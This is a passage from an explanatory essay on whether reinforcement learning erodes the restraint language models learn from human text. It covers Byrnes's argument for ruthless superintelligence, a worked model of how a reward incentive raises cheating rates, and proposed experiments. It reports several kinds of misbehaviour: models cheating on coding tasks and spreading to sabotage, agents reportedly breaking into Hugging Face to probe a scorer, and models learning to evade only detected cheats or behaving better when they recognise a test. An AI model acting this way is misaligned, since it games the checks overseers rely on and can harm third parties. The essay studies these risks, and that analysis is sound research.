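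The persona account explains why permission could matter so much. In the ticket clerk example, one overcharge made it much more likely that the clerk was dishonest. Cheating on a coding task similarly suggests a dishonest programmer, so training that makes cheating more likely also favours dishonest characters, who lie and sabotage in other situations too. But if the instructions permit the shortcut, honest programmers may use it as readily as dishonest ones, so using it would not be evidence of dishonesty.

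The result is harder to explain by reward alone, because training rewarded the same cheats with and without permission, yet the model learned different things about other situations. The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the added documents made the cheats easier to find. It does show that RL can change a model's behaviour far beyond the rewarded task, and that the text around an action can affect what the model learns from the reward.

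METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Training on scores might directly encourage an interest in scorers, but a character used to cheating would have the same interest.

### Must great ability be ruthless?

Byrnes offers an argument about where these tendencies lead. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. A "ruthless sociopath" in his sense doesn't care about other people or about rules except where they affect its own goals. His argument has five steps:

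1. An AI that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the actions that achieve this, since random actions almost never would.
2. Only two ways work in practice. One is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain results and searching for actions that bring them about. The other is imitating skilled people.
3. Search of this kind is ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever achieves the objective.
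4. Imitation isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. Present language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, so they inherit human restraint.
5. Imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge. ASI will therefore need consequentialism, whether it comes from a modified language model or from a new kind of AI.

The second step is less restrictive than it looks, because developers can combine the two methods, as they did in AlphaGo Master and do in current language models. Byrnes would accept this, but it means we can't tell how much human restraint a system has left just from knowing it is consequentialist.

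Byrnes bases the third step partly on the experience of people who built RL agents before language models became dominant. Those agents often found loopholes in their objectives. He expects a more capable agent to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and to consider drugging a person it was supposed to make happy. The optimiser at the fork similarly trampled the farmer's crops.

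How ruthless a system can be depends on which actions it can consider. A chess program will sacrifice any piece to win, but it won't bribe the referee, because it searches only over chess moves. Byrnes has no objection to such programs, but he worries about systems that understand people well enough to run a company, because they could also see the advantages of bribery. This argument is sound, but it makes the danger depend on how broad the search is as well as how powerful.

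People are a counterexample, since they plan and learn from reward but mostly don't behave like sociopaths. Byrnes says evolution gave them social instincts that programmers don't yet know how to give an AI. His claim that ruthlessness arises "by default" allows for exceptions, and an AI trained to imitate people might already be one.

We have good reason to accept the fourth step for typical behaviour, because imitation reproduces whatever is common in the text, and most travellers spare the crops. But the text also includes swindlers, and a model can portray them when the context calls for it. RL wasn't needed to make the Bing chatbot produce threats. Restraint learned from people also comes with their weaknesses, including a willingness to cheat when others seem to approve.

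The earlier thought experiment about models sealed in a data centre tested the first half of the fifth step. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes gives a reason why a system that could keep learning in that data centre would become ruthless. The system would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if it kept whatever seemed right, its mistakes would build up. He argues that only results can correct these mistakes, so the system must use results to decide what it learns. As more of its knowledge came from this process, human text would influence it less.

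A commenter replied that people in the data centre would also learn from results without becoming ruthless. A model that had learned human judgement well enough could use it to decide which lessons to keep, and reject a discovery that worked by harming someone. Byrnes doubts that the model would keep judging this way. Training a model to be honest relies on what it has learned from human text, where people who say they will be honest usually are. If later learning moved the model far from that text, the same training might no longer make it honest. Nobody has built a system that could settle this disagreement.

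### Does more RL wear away restraint?

Byrnes's argument implies that more RL will make present models more ruthless, because it dilutes what they learned from people. The earlier formula for RL with a penalty shows what this might look like. Suppose a human-like model cheats on one task in a thousand, honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, and cheating always earns 1. The best policy multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(0.4/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for leaving the human distribution.

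| β | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| No penalty | 100% |

A model that refrains from cheating will start to cheat if the incentive is strong enough, and the change can be abrupt. It doesn't need to cheat often at the start. If it cheated in 0.1% of rollouts, with 64 rollouts per task, about 6% of tasks would have at least one cheat for RL to reinforce.

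The result depends on whether cheating gets more reward than honest work. If the scorer catches half of all cheats and gives them nothing, cheating gets an average reward of 0.5, which is less than honest work gets. At β = 0.05, the rate of cheating then falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%, so more optimisation makes this model more honest. The amount of RL therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and a developer with good scorers could strengthen the restraint a model learned from imitation.

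Byrnes would answer that the model has learned only to avoid cheats that the scorer catches. In this example, cheating raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%, and a more capable model would find cheats that meet this condition. So the dispute is partly about whether scorers can improve as fast as the models they check, and partly about whether being caught teaches a model to be honest in general or only to watch for the scorer.

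RL that starts from a human-like model could also make the model more persistent while keeping its human-like aims. An engineer who learns from years of success and failure usually becomes better at engineering without losing interest in other people. RL reinforces what the model already does, so if its successful attempts come from a conscientious character, RL may strengthen that character. Starting from a human-like model doesn't guarantee this, since a successful cheat can be reinforced too. But the end result depends on which attempts succeed, and Byrnes's argument gives no reason to assume that the ruthless ones always do best.

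Nobody has measured how quickly RL dilutes restraint, and neither RL's share of the compute nor its share of the bits measures it. The Anthropic experiment suggests that dilution may be the wrong description. The model began misbehaving more widely when it learned to cheat, and much of that misbehaviour disappeared when the instructions allowed cheating, even though the model kept collecting the same rewards. This looks more like a switch to another character than the gradual loss of a human one. Longer RL training could still wear away whatever character the model started with, but the experiment didn't test that.

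### Evidence that would separate the views

The clearest experiment would train one base model with RL and save copies at regular intervals. Researchers would test each copy on the same new tasks, in which it could gain by deceiving or harming someone and the evidence suggested that nobody would find out. Repeating the training with different scorers and instructions would separate the effect of RL itself from the effects of which behaviour is rewarded and how the training presents that behaviour.

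| Test | If RL generally wears away restraint | If a human-like character can survive RL |
|---|---|---|
| More RL with scorers that catch nearly all cheating | Harmful conduct still rises on the new tasks | It stays low or falls |
| The same rewarded cheats, with and without permission | Permission helps less as RL continues | Permission goes on limiting the spread |
| A new character in the prompt | The model pursues the same aims whatever the character | Its aims change with the character |
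| RL from an imitator and from a random start, with equal final skill | Both become similarly ruthless | The imitator keeps more restraint |

The last comparison would have to use a simple environment, because a random policy can't learn most language tasks. The third must be interpreted carefully, since a character that survived RL very well might also resist a new prompt. Researchers would have to check which aims persisted and whether they included concern for people as well as success at the task.

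A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Monitoring its internal activity could help, as it did in the grid experiments, but a model's motives are much harder to recover than a map. And the results would apply only to the amounts of RL tested. Even if a model's restraint survived a tenfold increase in RL, it might not survive the centuries of independent learning that Byrnes has in mind.
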